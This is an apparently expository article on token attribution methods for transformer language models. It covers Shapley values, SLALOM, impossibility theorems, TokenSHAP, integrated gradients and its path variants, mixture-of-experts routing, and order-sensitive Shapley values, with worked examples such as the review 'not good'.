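Interaction methods are easier to evaluate when the right answer is known. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained models on artificial languages whose grammar they had written, until the models classified strings perfectly. Some interaction methods recovered the grammatical rules, but only in specific configurations, so an interaction index can miss structure that is certainly there.

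### Why a transformer can't simply add up its words

If interactions were rare, one number per token would do. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, prove that a simplified transformer can't avoid them. An additive model gives every token a fixed weight $w$ and adds the weights to a constant $b$:

$$F(t_1, \dots, t_n) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(t_i).$$

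A one-layer transformer that classifies reviews gives the same output for "perfect", "perfect perfect" and "perfect perfect perfect". Its output depends on the embedding at one position (the first in BERT, the last in GPT-2) and on the attention output there, which is an average of the value vectors with softmax weights that sum to one. All copies of "perfect" have the same value vector, so their average is the same however many there are. The embedding at the chosen position is also the same in all three texts. The additive model's output, however, must grow by $w(\text{perfect})$ with each added copy, so the two models can agree on all three texts only if that weight is zero.

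Leemann and colleagues extend the result to weights that depend on a token's position and to any number of layers, since each layer passes identical vectors to the next. The result covers every additive function except constants and functions of the first token alone.

The proof leaves out position encodings, which limits what it can show about word order. GPT-2 adds a different vector at each position, so its copies of "perfect" differ and the argument fails. Rotary encoding should be less of a problem, because it changes the weights in the average but not the value vectors. A start-of-text token would break the argument for either type of model by putting a different vector into the average.

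Leemann and colleagues answer that a model with position encodings could in theory count copies of a repeated word, but its later layers would have to undo the softmax for every possible sequence, which they consider impossible for networks of reasonable size. To test this, they trained unmodified BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 models on artificial texts made from ten words with known weights and labelled by an additive rule. The transformers' outputs stayed almost constant as the number of repetitions of "perfect" varied, while simple fully connected networks learned the rule well.

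They also computed Shapley values for the repeated word, whose true weight was 1.5. For BERT and GPT-2, the scores were too high in short texts and too low in long ones. Completeness explains this pattern because, if the output hardly depends on length, the same total has to be divided among more copies as the text gets longer.

### Two scores per token

As an alternative, Leemann and colleagues propose SLALOM, a simple model that imitates a transformer and has two scores per token. The value $v(t)$ is the log-odds the token would produce on its own, and the importance $s(t)$ determines its weight among other tokens:

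$$F(t_1, \dots, t_n) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}.$$

In one film review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so other words easily outweighed it. Repeating a word doesn't change the output, as in the simplified transformer.

SLALOM can't represent word order, however. It scores words regardless of position, so "not good" and "good not" always get the same output. Suppose "good" and "not" keep their log-odds of +2 and −1 from the invented review. Giving "good" twice the weight of "not" produces +1, which is right for "good not". But no weights can produce the −2 of "not good", because a weighted average of +2 and −1 never falls below −1. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM doesn't cover the meaning of phrases and clauses.

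SLALOM still did well in its developers' tests. They removed up to ten random tokens from a text and used each method's scores to predict how much the output would change. The version of SLALOM built for this purpose had up to 70% less error than the next best method. Shapley values did just as well as SLALOM on a different test, which inserts or deletes tokens in order of their scores and so checks only the ranking. Both averaged 0.032 across the three models (lower is better), and for GPT-2 Shapley values came first with 0.042, against 0.050 for SLALOM. With 5,000 samples, Shapley values took 11.6 seconds per text, while the two versions of SLALOM took 2.0 and 3.8 seconds. The GPT-2 in these tests was a sentiment classifier, so the figures don't directly apply to generated text.

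Shapley values apply to any value function, so they don't require an additive model. The scores for "perfect" correctly described transformers that had failed to learn the additive rule. However, these results show that the scores can't be treated as weights that one can subtract to predict the effect of removing a word. Someone who sees +0.5 for "good" might expect removing the word to lower the log-odds of a favourable sentence by 0.5, but removing it from "not good" raises them by 1.

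### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result for every method that is complete and linear, which includes Shapley values and integrated gradients. Such a method can do no better than random guessing when someone uses its scores to infer how the model behaves near the input, for example whether the prediction rises when a feature increases slightly.

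With a single feature, completeness fixes the score as the model's output at the actual input minus its average output over the baseline. Two models can have the same output at that input and the same average, even if one is rising there and the other is falling. Their scores are then identical, so the score can't be used to tell them apart.

The theorem's two main assumptions are that the inputs are continuous and that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that bend in this way. Neural networks easily satisfy the second. The first doesn't fit tokens so well because they are discrete, but it does fit integrated gradients, which works on continuous token embeddings. Bilodeau and colleagues ran their experiments on tabular data and images, not text.

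A similar problem arises with words that are simply present or absent, though. Consider an additive model in which "not" contributes −2.5 and "good" contributes +0.5. Its Shapley values for "not good" are the same as in the table above. But removing "good" lowers the additive model's target score by 0.5, while in the original example it raises the score by 1. A reader can't tell from the Shapley values which will happen, but can find out by running the model once without "good". Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a similar approach, which is to decide what you want to know about the model and then evaluate it repeatedly on inputs that answer the question.

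Papers that respond to the theorem differ on what to give up. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes from it that choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) rejects completeness as too restrictive and keeps only linearity. It starts with functions simple enough to have an obvious explanation and builds the scores for complicated models from them. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) instead changes the value function, and reports that this avoids all the known cases in which Shapley values gave unsatisfactory results for classifiers.

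*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes the theorem as unsurprising, because a linear summary can't capture a highly non-linear function. Its own theorems show that attribution fails even for very simple functions if a single group of features is correlated. The paper proposes scoring groups of features instead. In the invented review, "not good" would become one unit with a score of −2, so there would be no interaction to divide between the two words. This is sensible when a reader knows which words belong together, but it can't show what their order contributed.

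Correlation between features can also make Shapley values change when a model is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) found that, in 68% of 77 public datasets, retraining a model with a different random seed changed its most important feature according to Shapley values. The paper doesn't attribute this to a fault in Shapley values, which were correct for each model. The words of a text are heavily correlated, so something similar could well happen with language models, but hardly anyone retrains a large one to check.

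The Mindful Modeler newsletter post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* takes a more relaxed view, defending imperfect methods as long as they do more good than harm. It notes that for a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times its value, minus the average effect, and that for additive models the scores also match the true curves. Interactions make the scores harder to interpret. This defence is fair for many models of tabular data but weaker for transformers, which can't be additive according to Leemann and colleagues.

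### The cost of an average over subsets

An exact calculation needs the target score for every subset of the tokens. Ten tokens have 1,024 subsets, and 40 tokens have about 1.1 trillion. In practice, programs average over a random sample of reveal orders instead. One reveal order of a 40-token prompt takes about 40 runs of the model, so a hundred orders take about 4,000. The score changes within an order always add up to the difference between the scores of the full text and the baseline, so the total is exact even when the individual token scores are noisy.

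Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* puts the minimum at a couple of hundred runs. Its example has an eight-token prompt and a six-token reply, which gives 48 scores, one for each pair of prompt and reply tokens. With an open model, a longer reply doesn't have to increase the number of runs, because one run on an altered prompt followed by the fixed reply gives the probabilities of all six reply tokens. This is harder with closed models, because some provide no probabilities and others provide only those of the most likely tokens.

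### Value functions for generated text

TokenSHAP is designed for models that return only text. Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, delete some of the prompt's tokens, join up the rest, let the model write a new response, and compare it with the response to the full prompt:

$$v(S) = \cos\bigl(\text{TF-IDF}(r(S)),\ \text{TF-IDF}(r(N))\bigr),$$

where $r(S)$ is the response to the tokens in $S$. A TF-IDF vector has one entry per word, which counts how often the word occurs and gives rare words more weight. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if the responses share no words.

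In its usual form, TF-IDF ignores word order. If deleting a token changed the response from "The doctors visited the lawyers" to "The lawyers visited the doctors", the similarity would be 1, the same as for identical responses. Harmless rewording, however, lowers the similarity. Rauba and colleagues give the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy", which make the same recommendation. They also warn against comparing single responses, since a model that samples its words can give different responses to the same prompt. TokenSHAP uses one response for each altered prompt.

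TokenSHAP's estimate also differs from the Shapley value. It is the average similarity over the sampled prompts that contain a token, minus the average over those that don't. If the sample included every subset, each would count equally, whereas the Shapley formula gives more weight to very small and very large subsets. Suppose three tokens are worth 1 together, and any smaller subset of them is worth 0. Each token has a Shapley value of 1/3, but the difference between the averages is 1/4. This difference is called the Banzhaf value, and it is not complete, meaning that the tokens' values need not add up to their joint worth. TokenSHAP rescales its scores at the end, which can correct their total but not, in general, their proportions.

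TokenSHAP's sample always includes the prompts with exactly one token missing. If it uses only those prompts, it ranks tokens in the same order as occlusion. Horovicz and Goldshmidt found that adding random subsets improved accuracy once the sample reached about 40% of all subsets. For a 20-token prompt, the model would have to generate about 420,000 responses to reach that level.

The TokenSHAP paper tested its method by inserting random words into prompts and checking whether those words got lower scores than the real ones. The average difference was 0.033 for TokenSHAP and 0.019 for Llama 3 when prompted to rate the words. Random scores produced a difference of 0.017, although they should produce none on average, so a good part of TokenSHAP's lead could be noise.

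*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids running the language model on incomplete text. It looks for the words in a source document that support a particular word of the reply, such as a name or a year. For each token in the document, it stores a vector that represents the text leading up to that token, for example from the start of the sentence. It then computes the same kind of vector for the question plus the reply so far, and finds the $K$ closest stored vectors. Each of these neighbours votes for the token that came next in the document, and closer neighbours count more. $v(S)$ is 1 if the vote among the tokens in $S$ picks the word that the model wrote, and 0 otherwise.

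Suppose the document contains "The meeting is on Tuesday" and the reply begins "It will be on". The stored vector for "The meeting is on" is probably close to the vector for the question and the unfinished reply, so "Tuesday" gets a vote. Because the value function is a simple vote, Xiao and colleagues can compute the Shapley values exactly, in time roughly proportional to the square of the document's length. They report 11 to 23% higher accuracy than earlier methods on two of their four benchmarks.

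TokenShapley takes word order into account through the vectors for the preceding text. Removing a token removes its vote, but the vectors of later tokens still reflect it, so the method never has to use text with missing words. The drawback is that the scores describe the vote, not the language model. A document token can also get a positive score only if it is identical to the word in the reply. If a document reads "The film was not good", TokenShapley could trace the word "good" in a reply to its source, but it could never give "not" a positive score for the reply "bad".

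## Does the path used by integrated gradients make sense for text?

Occlusion and Shapley values depend on removing tokens from the text. Integrated gradients instead fades all the tokens in from the baseline to full strength and adds up how sensitive the target score is to each one along the way. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and tried it on images, molecules and text. Economists already had the same rule, called Aumann-Shapley, for dividing a project's cost among its participants.

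A simpler method would use only the gradient at the real text, which is the rate at which the target score changes when an input changes slightly. This method's weakness is saturation. Once the probability of an answer is close to 1, a small change to any word hardly affects it, so even the words that produced the answer get attributions near zero. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is responsible for the entire rise.

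Let $x$ stand for the embeddings of the real text and $x'$ for the baseline. The score for coordinate $j$ of token $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_{ij} = (x_{ij} - x'_{ij}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_{ij}}\, d\alpha,$$

and a token's attribution score is the sum over all its coordinates. The number $\alpha$ runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real text). Because the path is a straight line, at $\alpha = 0.3$ every coordinate of every token has moved 30% of the way. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus: the small changes along the path add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, provided that $F$ has no jumps.

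### Fading in a two-word review

In the invented review "not good", let $a$ be the extent to which "not" is present and $b$ the extent to which "good" is, each between 0 and 1. The function

$$f(a, b) = -a + 2b - 3ab$$

gives the same four scores as the earlier table (0, −1, +2 and −2). Its sensitivity to "not" is $-1 - 3b$ and its sensitivity to "good" is $2 - 3a$. On the straight path $a$ and $b$ both equal $\alpha$, so

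$$\mathrm{IG}_{\text{not}} = \int_0^1 (-1 - 3\alpha)\, d\alpha = -2.5, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_{\text{good}} = \int_0^1 (2 - 3\alpha)\, d\alpha = +0.5.$$

Real models can produce a similar split. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) used a classifier that measures how strongly a text expresses goal-directed action. In a sentence containing "are not lazy", the word "not" got most of the credit. They therefore added up the scores of grammatically linked words.

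The scores −2.5 and +0.5 are also the Shapley values. The interaction term $-3ab$ adds $-3\alpha$ to the sensitivity of each word, and $\alpha$ averages one half over the path, so each word gets half of the interaction. A joint effect of three words would be a product of three factors, so its contribution to each word's sensitivity would be proportional to $\alpha^2$. The average of $\alpha^2$ over the path is one third, so each word would get a third of the effect, as in the Shapley value.

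This agreement depends on $f$ being linear in each word separately, which a neural network may not be. If the interaction term were $-3a^2b$, the four scores in the table would stay the same, and so would the Shapley values, which depend only on those scores. But integrated gradients would now give −3 to "not" and +1 to "good". Sundararajan and colleagues give a more extreme example, the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Along the straight path $x_1$ is always smaller, so it gets all the credit, whereas the Shapley value gives half to each. They consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

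Like the Shapley calculation, the path to "not good" never passes through "good not", so integrated gradients has no separate score for order either.

In practice, a program approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at $m$ evenly spaced points. With 10 points the scores for "not good" add up to −2.3 instead of −2, and with 50 points to −2.06. Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking the sum and adding points if it is too far off. They found that 20 to 300 points were enough to bring it within 5%, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. Autoregressive models can also need many points. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried nine settings between 100 and 1,500 points and found that the error levelled off at around 500 for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models. A Qwen model converged more slowly, so the paper used 1,000 points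 for it.

The straight line is one of many possible paths from the baseline to the text. Another is to reveal the words one at a time, and the Shapley value averages over every order of doing so. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the simplest path, and as the only single path that always gives equal scores to inputs with equal values and interchangeable roles. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and gives other sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies. But these axioms concern functions of numbers and don't require the points along the path to be meaningful text.

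### What lies between the baseline and a word

The straight path used by integrated gradients passes through points that are not the embedding of any word, such as half the embedding of "good". A photograph at half brightness is still a photograph, but a language model never receives half an embedding in ordinary use. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines an attribution as faithful only if training covered the altered inputs on which it relies. The straight path fails that condition in an ordinary autoregressive model. Starting from a mask token with a trained embedding would help only at the start of the path, since the model would still not have trained on the points between the mask and the word.

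Many current models also rescale each vector to a standard length before the first attention layer. With a zero baseline, the path changes only each vector's length, so the rescaling partly undoes the fading, and the words come in less smoothly than the formula implies.

Another problem is that integrated gradients fades in all the words together. In the example, the sensitivity to "good" is $2 - 3a$, which is positive while "not" is less than two thirds present and negative after that. The score of +0.5 for "good" averages the sensitivity over the whole path, but "not" is fully present, as it is in the actual review, only at the end. In a longer text, every word's score comes mostly from contexts in which all the other words are partly missing.

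The starting point is also arbitrary. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the zero vector for text because training tends to leave unimportant words with short embeddings. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) lists the average embedding, the unknown-word token and the mask token as alternatives. It compares eight versions of integrated gradients, one for each combination of two baselines, two numbers of points along the path and two target scores.

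Tests haven't settled which baseline is best, even for masked models. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) found that a mask baseline worked much better than padding for BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, three masked language models fine-tuned as classifiers. Aghababaei and colleagues, whose classifier also builds on RoBERTa, found the mask slightly but consistently worse than padding, the zero vector and the average embedding. The two studies used different tasks, which may explain the disagreement. In the second study, the mask produced the least faithful scores even though it had the smallest integration error, meaning it came closest to satisfying completeness.

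Using many baselines makes the attributions depend less on any single one. *XU-RS* (2026) computed integrated gradients for a language model from 128 baselines, with 512 points along the path for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five. This took 73,216 gradient evaluations, not counting earlier runs and checks.

The way a model encodes position also complicates the choice of path. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token embedding. Interpolating the sum mixes the credit for a token with the credit for its position. A programmer can instead keep the position vectors at their real values and interpolate only the token embeddings, or interpolate only the position vectors to give positions their own scores. Rotary encoding is applied inside attention, so the input has no position vector to interpolate. Each token keeps its real position along the whole path, and the token scores include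 any effect of position.

### Paths that stay near real words

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replaced the straight line with a crooked path that stays close to real words. Their algorithm builds the path backwards, from the word to the baseline:

1. Choose an anchor from among the nearest neighbours of the current word in the embedding space.
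2. Adjust the anchor's coordinates where necessary, so that each lies between the current word's value and the baseline's.
3. Make the adjusted vector the next point on the path, and continue from the anchor.

The path from "good" to the baseline might pass through "decent" and "okay". Adjusting the points stops the path from doubling back, but it also moves them away from real words. On average, the adjusted points were still closer to a real word than points on the straight line were. For DistilBERT on one set of film reviews, the average distance to the nearest word was 0.23, compared with 0.34 for the straight line.

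Sanyal and Ren tested their method on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa classifiers with three collections of film reviews, and report that it did better than ordinary integrated gradients in eight of the nine combinations. One measure is the change in the log-probability of the original prediction when the 20% of words with the highest scores are blanked out. A more negative number is better because it means those words mattered more. For DistilBERT on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST2), a set of short reviews, the figure improved from −0.95 to −1.26.

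Their own control experiment casts doubt on this explanation, though. On the IMDB reviews, again with DistilBERT, ordinary integrated gradients scored −0.45 and the best version of the new method scored −0.88. Anchors picked at random from the whole vocabulary scored −0.83, so most of the gain didn't depend on passing through related words.

The crooked path also makes integration harder. Adding points makes the path longer, so the completeness error grows instead of shrinking. Sanyal and Ren inserted midpoints between existing points, which cut the error on SST2 from 4.9% to 1.9% but worsened the score on the blanking test from −1.26 to −1.18.

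Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, keep the path close to the straight line by marking evenly spaced points on the line and choosing an anchor word near each. Their method scored −1.65 for DistilBERT on SST2, compared with the −0.95 they list for ordinary integrated gradients. But they switched the baseline from padding to the mask token, while the −0.95 comes from Sanyal and Ren, who used padding. With a mask baseline, Enguehard got −1.96 from ordinary integrated gradients for the same model and dataset. Enguehard also found that, when both methods used the mask, the straight path beat Sanyal and Ren's path on this test in all nine combinations of model and dataset. In these experiments, the choice of baseline seems to have mattered more than keeping the path near real words.

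### Moving one word at a time

Enguehard's own method, sequential integrated gradients, addresses the problem of context. Each word gets its own path, which starts from the real text with only that word masked. The word then fades in while all the others stay at full strength. In "not good", the score for "not" is the integral of $-1 - 3b$ with $b$ fixed at 1, and the score for "good" is the integral of $2 - 3a$ with $a$ fixed at 1:

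$$\int_0^1 (-1 - 3)\, da = -4, \qquad \int_0^1 (2 - 3)\, db = -1.$$

These are the occlusion scores because completeness holds along each separate path. The coordinates of token $i$ add up to the target score on the real text minus the score with token $i$ masked, which is how occlusion is defined when the filler is a mask. Enguehard then divides all the scores by a common factor, but this changes neither their signs nor their ranking. One could get the same ranking without gradients by running the model once on the full text and once for each masked word. The method therefore shares occlusion's weakness with repeated facts.

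On the blanking test, sequential integrated gradients did better than the ordinary version in eight of nine pairings of a model (BERT, DistilBERT or RoBERTa) with a set of film reviews. The test removes words from an otherwise complete text, which favors scores that measure the effect of removing a word. The comparison didn't include occlusion, so the experiment doesn't show whether the integral added anything.

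Because every word needs its own path, the amount of computation grows with the length of the text. Enguehard showed that 10 points per word still gave better results than 250 points of the ordinary method, which takes about the same computation for a 25-word sentence. Aghababaei and colleagues found that, with their classifier, the sequential version was better on only one of two measures, and only for texts of up to 10 tokens. It took 4.7 seconds per short text, compared with 0.45 seconds for ordinary integrated gradients.

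### Tests on autoregressive models

These comparisons of paths all used masked models that classify text or pick out an answer from it. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) tested both the ordinary and the sequential method on six autoregressive models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its measure of faithfulness is like the one Zhao and Shan used for ReAGent, where 0 means no better than random scores. The table gives averages over the six models.

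| Method | Completing a fact | Word pairs separated by a distracting sentence | Continuing a biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 2.25 | 1.78 |
| Sequential integrated gradients | 0.26 | 1.36 | 2.55 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Occlusion | 0.46 | 3.01 | 3.67 |
| Noiser | 1.81 | 5.07 | 5.58 |

The sequential method was worse than the ordinary one for every model on the first two tasks and better for five of the six on the third, so Enguehard's result for masked models doesn't simply carry over. In the middle column, the two Gemma models have identical figures for most methods, which looks like a copying error, so those results may be unreliable. The paper's own method, Noiser, which adds a small amount of noise to each embedding, ranked first throughout.

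Sequential integrated gradients and occlusion should rank tokens identically if they use the same filler and the integration is accurate. The large gaps between them in the table must come from different fillers, integration error, or the way the software combined and scaled the scores.

Gradient times input multiplies each embedding by the gradient at the real text. This is equivalent to integrated gradients with a zero baseline and the gradient taken only at the real text, so including the rest of the path made the average scores slightly worse in this experiment. *Jacobian Scopes* found a similar result in six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on two datasets. It replaced the highest-scoring tokens with zero vectors and measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct next token. Integrated gradients did clearly better than gradient times input in only one of the 12 combinations of model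 and dataset, Gemma-3 4B on translation, and clearly worse in six.

*Jacobian Scopes* used 20 points per path, far fewer than the 500 or more that similar models seem to need for accurate integration. Evidence from masked models suggests that more points would not have helped. When Enguehard went from 50 to 250 points with BERT, the completeness error fell from 0.30 to 0.06, but the blanking test result barely changed, from −0.98 to −1.00.

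### When the path switches experts

For some models, no practical number of points is enough. Many of the largest open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. As a token's embedding moves from the baseline to its actual value, the router may switch to different experts, and the target score can jump. The gradients along the path don't capture this jump. If the target score were 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second, the gradient would be zero on both sides of the jump, and the attribution scores would add up to 0 even though the target score changed by 1.

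Nguyen measured the effect in OLMoE-1B-7B on 60 questions, using a zero baseline. The residual is the difference between the sum of the attribution scores and the actual change in the target score, as a percentage of that change. The router chose experts afresh at every point on the path in one condition, and kept the experts it had chosen for the real text in the other.

| Points on the path | Median residual, experts chosen afresh | Median residual, experts frozen |
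|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56% | – |
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

When the router chose experts afresh, the error was large and didn't converge as the number of points grew. Freezing the experts reduced the error for all 60 questions at 50 points and for 57 of the 60 at 200. Nguyen's code was accurate to within 0.001% on a linear model, so a programming error is an unlikely explanation. Small trials with Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral-8x7B also gave large, erratic errors when the router could switch experts.

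When the choice of experts is frozen, the scores describe a modified model instead of the original. The modified model uses the experts chosen for the complete text even when most of the text is absent. Some of the error also remains, so the jumps are probably not the only cause.

The scores from OLMoE were still useful for ranking tokens. Nguyen checked this with a deletion test, which removes tokens in order of their scores and records how quickly the target score falls, and an insertion test, which adds them in the same order and records how quickly it rises. The rankings beat random ones for 91% of the target tokens under deletion and 78% under insertion. The size of the residual was only weakly correlated with how well a ranking did (−0.26 and −0.22).

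Nguyen also points out that the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers methods that are complete and linear, so it doesn't apply to integrated gradients, which is incomplete here. But being outside the theorem's scope doesn't make the scores any more informative.

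## Can a token's position receive its own score?

A model that uses word order and one that ignores it can have the same ordinary Shapley values for "not good", because the calculation never includes "good not". To include the reversed text, Lu and Datta's method, Order-sensitive Shapley Values, treats a text of $n$ tokens as a game with $2n$ players, one for each word's presence and one for each word's position. The presence score measures how much it matters that the word is in the text, and the position score measures how much it matters that the word is where it is.

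The formula is the Shapley formula with $2n$ in place of $n$:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N' \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(2n-|S|-1)!}{(2n)!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N'$ contains all the words and all the places. To compute $v(S)$, a program puts fillers in for the missing words, shuffles the words whose places are missing, and averages the target score over the results. So this method really does move words around. All $2n$ scores together still satisfy completeness. If every place counts as present from the start, nothing moves, the place scores are zero and the word scores are the ordinary Shapley values.

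### Absolute position and relative order

There are two ways to shuffle. Suppose the text is $(a, b, c, d)$, all four words are present, and $S$ contains only the positions of $a$ and $b$.

| Version | What stays fixed | Possible arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute position | $a$ in slot 1, $b$ in slot 2 | abcd, abdc |
| Relative order | $b$ directly after $a$ | abcd, abdc, cabd, dabc, cdab, dcab |

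In the absolute version, a word's position matters if the output changes when the word leaves its exact slot. In the relative version, the words with known positions can shift along the text together, so a word's position matters only if the output depends on where the word sits relative to others. Lu and Datta use the gap between the two versions as a diagnostic. Grammar rarely depends on whether a word is second or third in the text, so a position that scores much higher in the absolute version suggests that the model has learned a shortcut.

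### The two-word review with four players

The invented review "not good" has four players: the two words and their two positions. In the absolute version, fixing one word's position also fixes the other's, since only one position is left. The text is therefore either in its real order or fully shuffled.

| Words present | At least one place known | No place known |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
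| not | −1 | −1 |
| good | +2 | +2 |
| both | −2 | −0.5 |

The −0.5 is the average of −2 for "not good" and +1 for "good not". Knowing the order therefore adds −1.5, but only when both words are present. The first row below applies the formula to these values. The other rows show the relative version, the reversed review, and a model that ignores order and assigns −2 to both arrangements.

| Case | not | good | Place of "not" | Place of "good" | Total |
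|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not good", absolute | −2.375 | +0.625 | −0.125 | −0.125 | −2 |
| "not good", relative | −2.125 | +0.875 | −0.375 | −0.375 | −2 |
| "good not", absolute | −1.125 | +1.875 | +0.125 | +0.125 | +1 |
| "not good", model that ignores order | −2.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

A model that ignores order now gets different scores from one that uses it. The signs also show that the actual order lowers the target score in "not good" and raises it in "good not".

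The sizes are harder to interpret. In the absolute version, the two places receive only −0.25 of the −1.5 order effect, and the words receive the rest. Revealing the place of "not" changes the target score only if both words are already present and the place of "good" is still unknown. That happens in 2 of the 24 reveal orders, so the place of "not" receives 2/24 × −1.5 = −0.125. In most of the other orders, a word is revealed after a place and receives the order effect.

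The relative version gives more credit to the places. In that version, knowing one word's place doesn't determine the order, because a single word can go in either slot. The order effect therefore appears only when all four players are present, and each gets a quarter of it. In both versions, the place scores look small even for a model whose output changes from 12% to 73% when two words trade places. The scores are therefore better suited to comparing models, or words within a text, than to judging how much order matters overall.

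### Three models with the same ordinary explanation

Lu and Datta first tested the method on small networks trained for tasks with known answers. Each input was a sequence of eight symbols from a vocabulary of 200. One network had to detect sequences that begin with a repeated symbol, another any two equal neighbours, and the third any repetition. A sequence like 1 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 is a positive case for all three.

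Ordinary Shapley values were the same for all three networks, with equal credit for the first two symbols and none for the others. The new scores also gave credit to the first two positions, but only in the first two networks. The relative version of these scores differed between those two networks. For the network that detects equal neighbours, it gave much the same result as the absolute version, because the pair counts wherever it appears. For the network that depends on the beginning of the sequence, it spread the credit over all eight positions, because moving any symbol nearly always pushes the pair away from the start.

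The table shows how well each method's scores correlated with the true answer for the transformer networks.

| Method | Words and places | Words only |
|---|---|---|
| Order-sensitive Shapley, absolute | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Order-sensitive Shapley, relative | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary Shapley | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Gradient alone | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline for positions | 0.05 | 0.55 |
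| Integrated gradients, shuffled baseline for positions | 0.12 | 0.52 |

Ordinary Shapley values scored 0.76, about as high as they could. Lu and Datta counted the missing position scores as zeros, so even perfect word scores would give correlations of 0.65 on each of the first two tasks and 1 on the third, an average of 0.77.

The gradient methods failed even with separate position embeddings. Lu and Datta suggest that a fixed baseline for the position embeddings doesn't correspond to any valid sequence, that the shuffled baseline converges poorly, and that the points along the path may not represent any sequence either. But integrated gradients also did badly on the words alone, and its results varied widely between runs, so its failure isn't specific to positions.

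The extra players made the calculation about seven times as expensive, with an average of 2,299 altered inputs per sequence instead of 331.

### Inference from one sentence to another

Lu and Datta began their tests on real language with HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that judge by shared words. They compared the BERT classifier from the doctors-and-lawyers example with two versions that other researchers had trained not to be misled by shared words. One had extra training pairs in which the second sentence inverts the first, and the other had further training on examples that a bag-of-words model can't learn.

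The target score was the probability of "follows" minus the probability of "doesn't follow". The sums below are averaged over the sentence patterns where "doesn't follow" is correct, so a negative score means a push towards the right answer.

| BERT model | Sum of word scores | Sum of place scores | Accuracy on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.01 | −0.60 | 58% |
| Inverted sentences added | 0.36 | −0.58 | 67% |
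| Hard examples | 0.37 | −0.69 | 72% |

Lu and Datta conclude that the original model hardly uses order. This fits the pairs with swapped nouns, where the position scores were small. Across all the patterns, though, the position scores favored the right answer more than half as strongly as the word scores did.

Ordinary Shapley values explained the two retrained models identically on the pairs with swapped nouns. According to the new scores, the model trained on inverted sentences was no more sensitive to order than before and had only become less likely to treat shared words as evidence for a positive label. If so, it should make mistakes when the second sentence is an exact copy of the first. Lu and Datta built a set of such pairs, and the model was right only 64% of the time, compared with 100% for the original model and 94% for the model trained on hard examples.

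This was a successful prediction of a fault that nobody had looked for, but the scores don't fully explain it. The two retrained models have similar sums, but their accuracy on identical sentences differs by 30 points. The results were partly reversed on the patterns where "follows" is correct. There, the place scores pushed towards the wrong answer in all three models, and training on inverted sentences reduced that push more (from −0.37 to −0.09) than training on hard examples did (to −0.22). Lu and Datta think overfitting may explain this too.

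### "Good not gonna lie"

In the second test, on negation, Lu and Datta gave sentences such as "The movie is not good" to four sentiment classifiers, built on DistilBERT, BERT, RoBERTa and StructBERT. All four classified nearly every sentence correctly. In "not bad", both words had high place scores in all four models. In "not good", the place scores were lower, and in DistilBERT and BERT they were negligible. This is probably because "not" leans negative by itself. A model can classify "not good" correctly by adding up a negative and a positive word, but it needs the word order to classify "not bad" as positive.

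If DistilBERT and BERT don't check that "not" comes before "good", a "not" just after "good" should mislead them. Lu and Datta added phrases such as "not gonna lie" to the end of plain sentences, producing "The movie is good not gonna lie". The table shows the models' accuracy on positive sentences.

| Where the phrase stands | DistilBERT | BERT | RoBERTa | StructBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | 85% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
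| At the end, after a comma | 96% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| At the beginning | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

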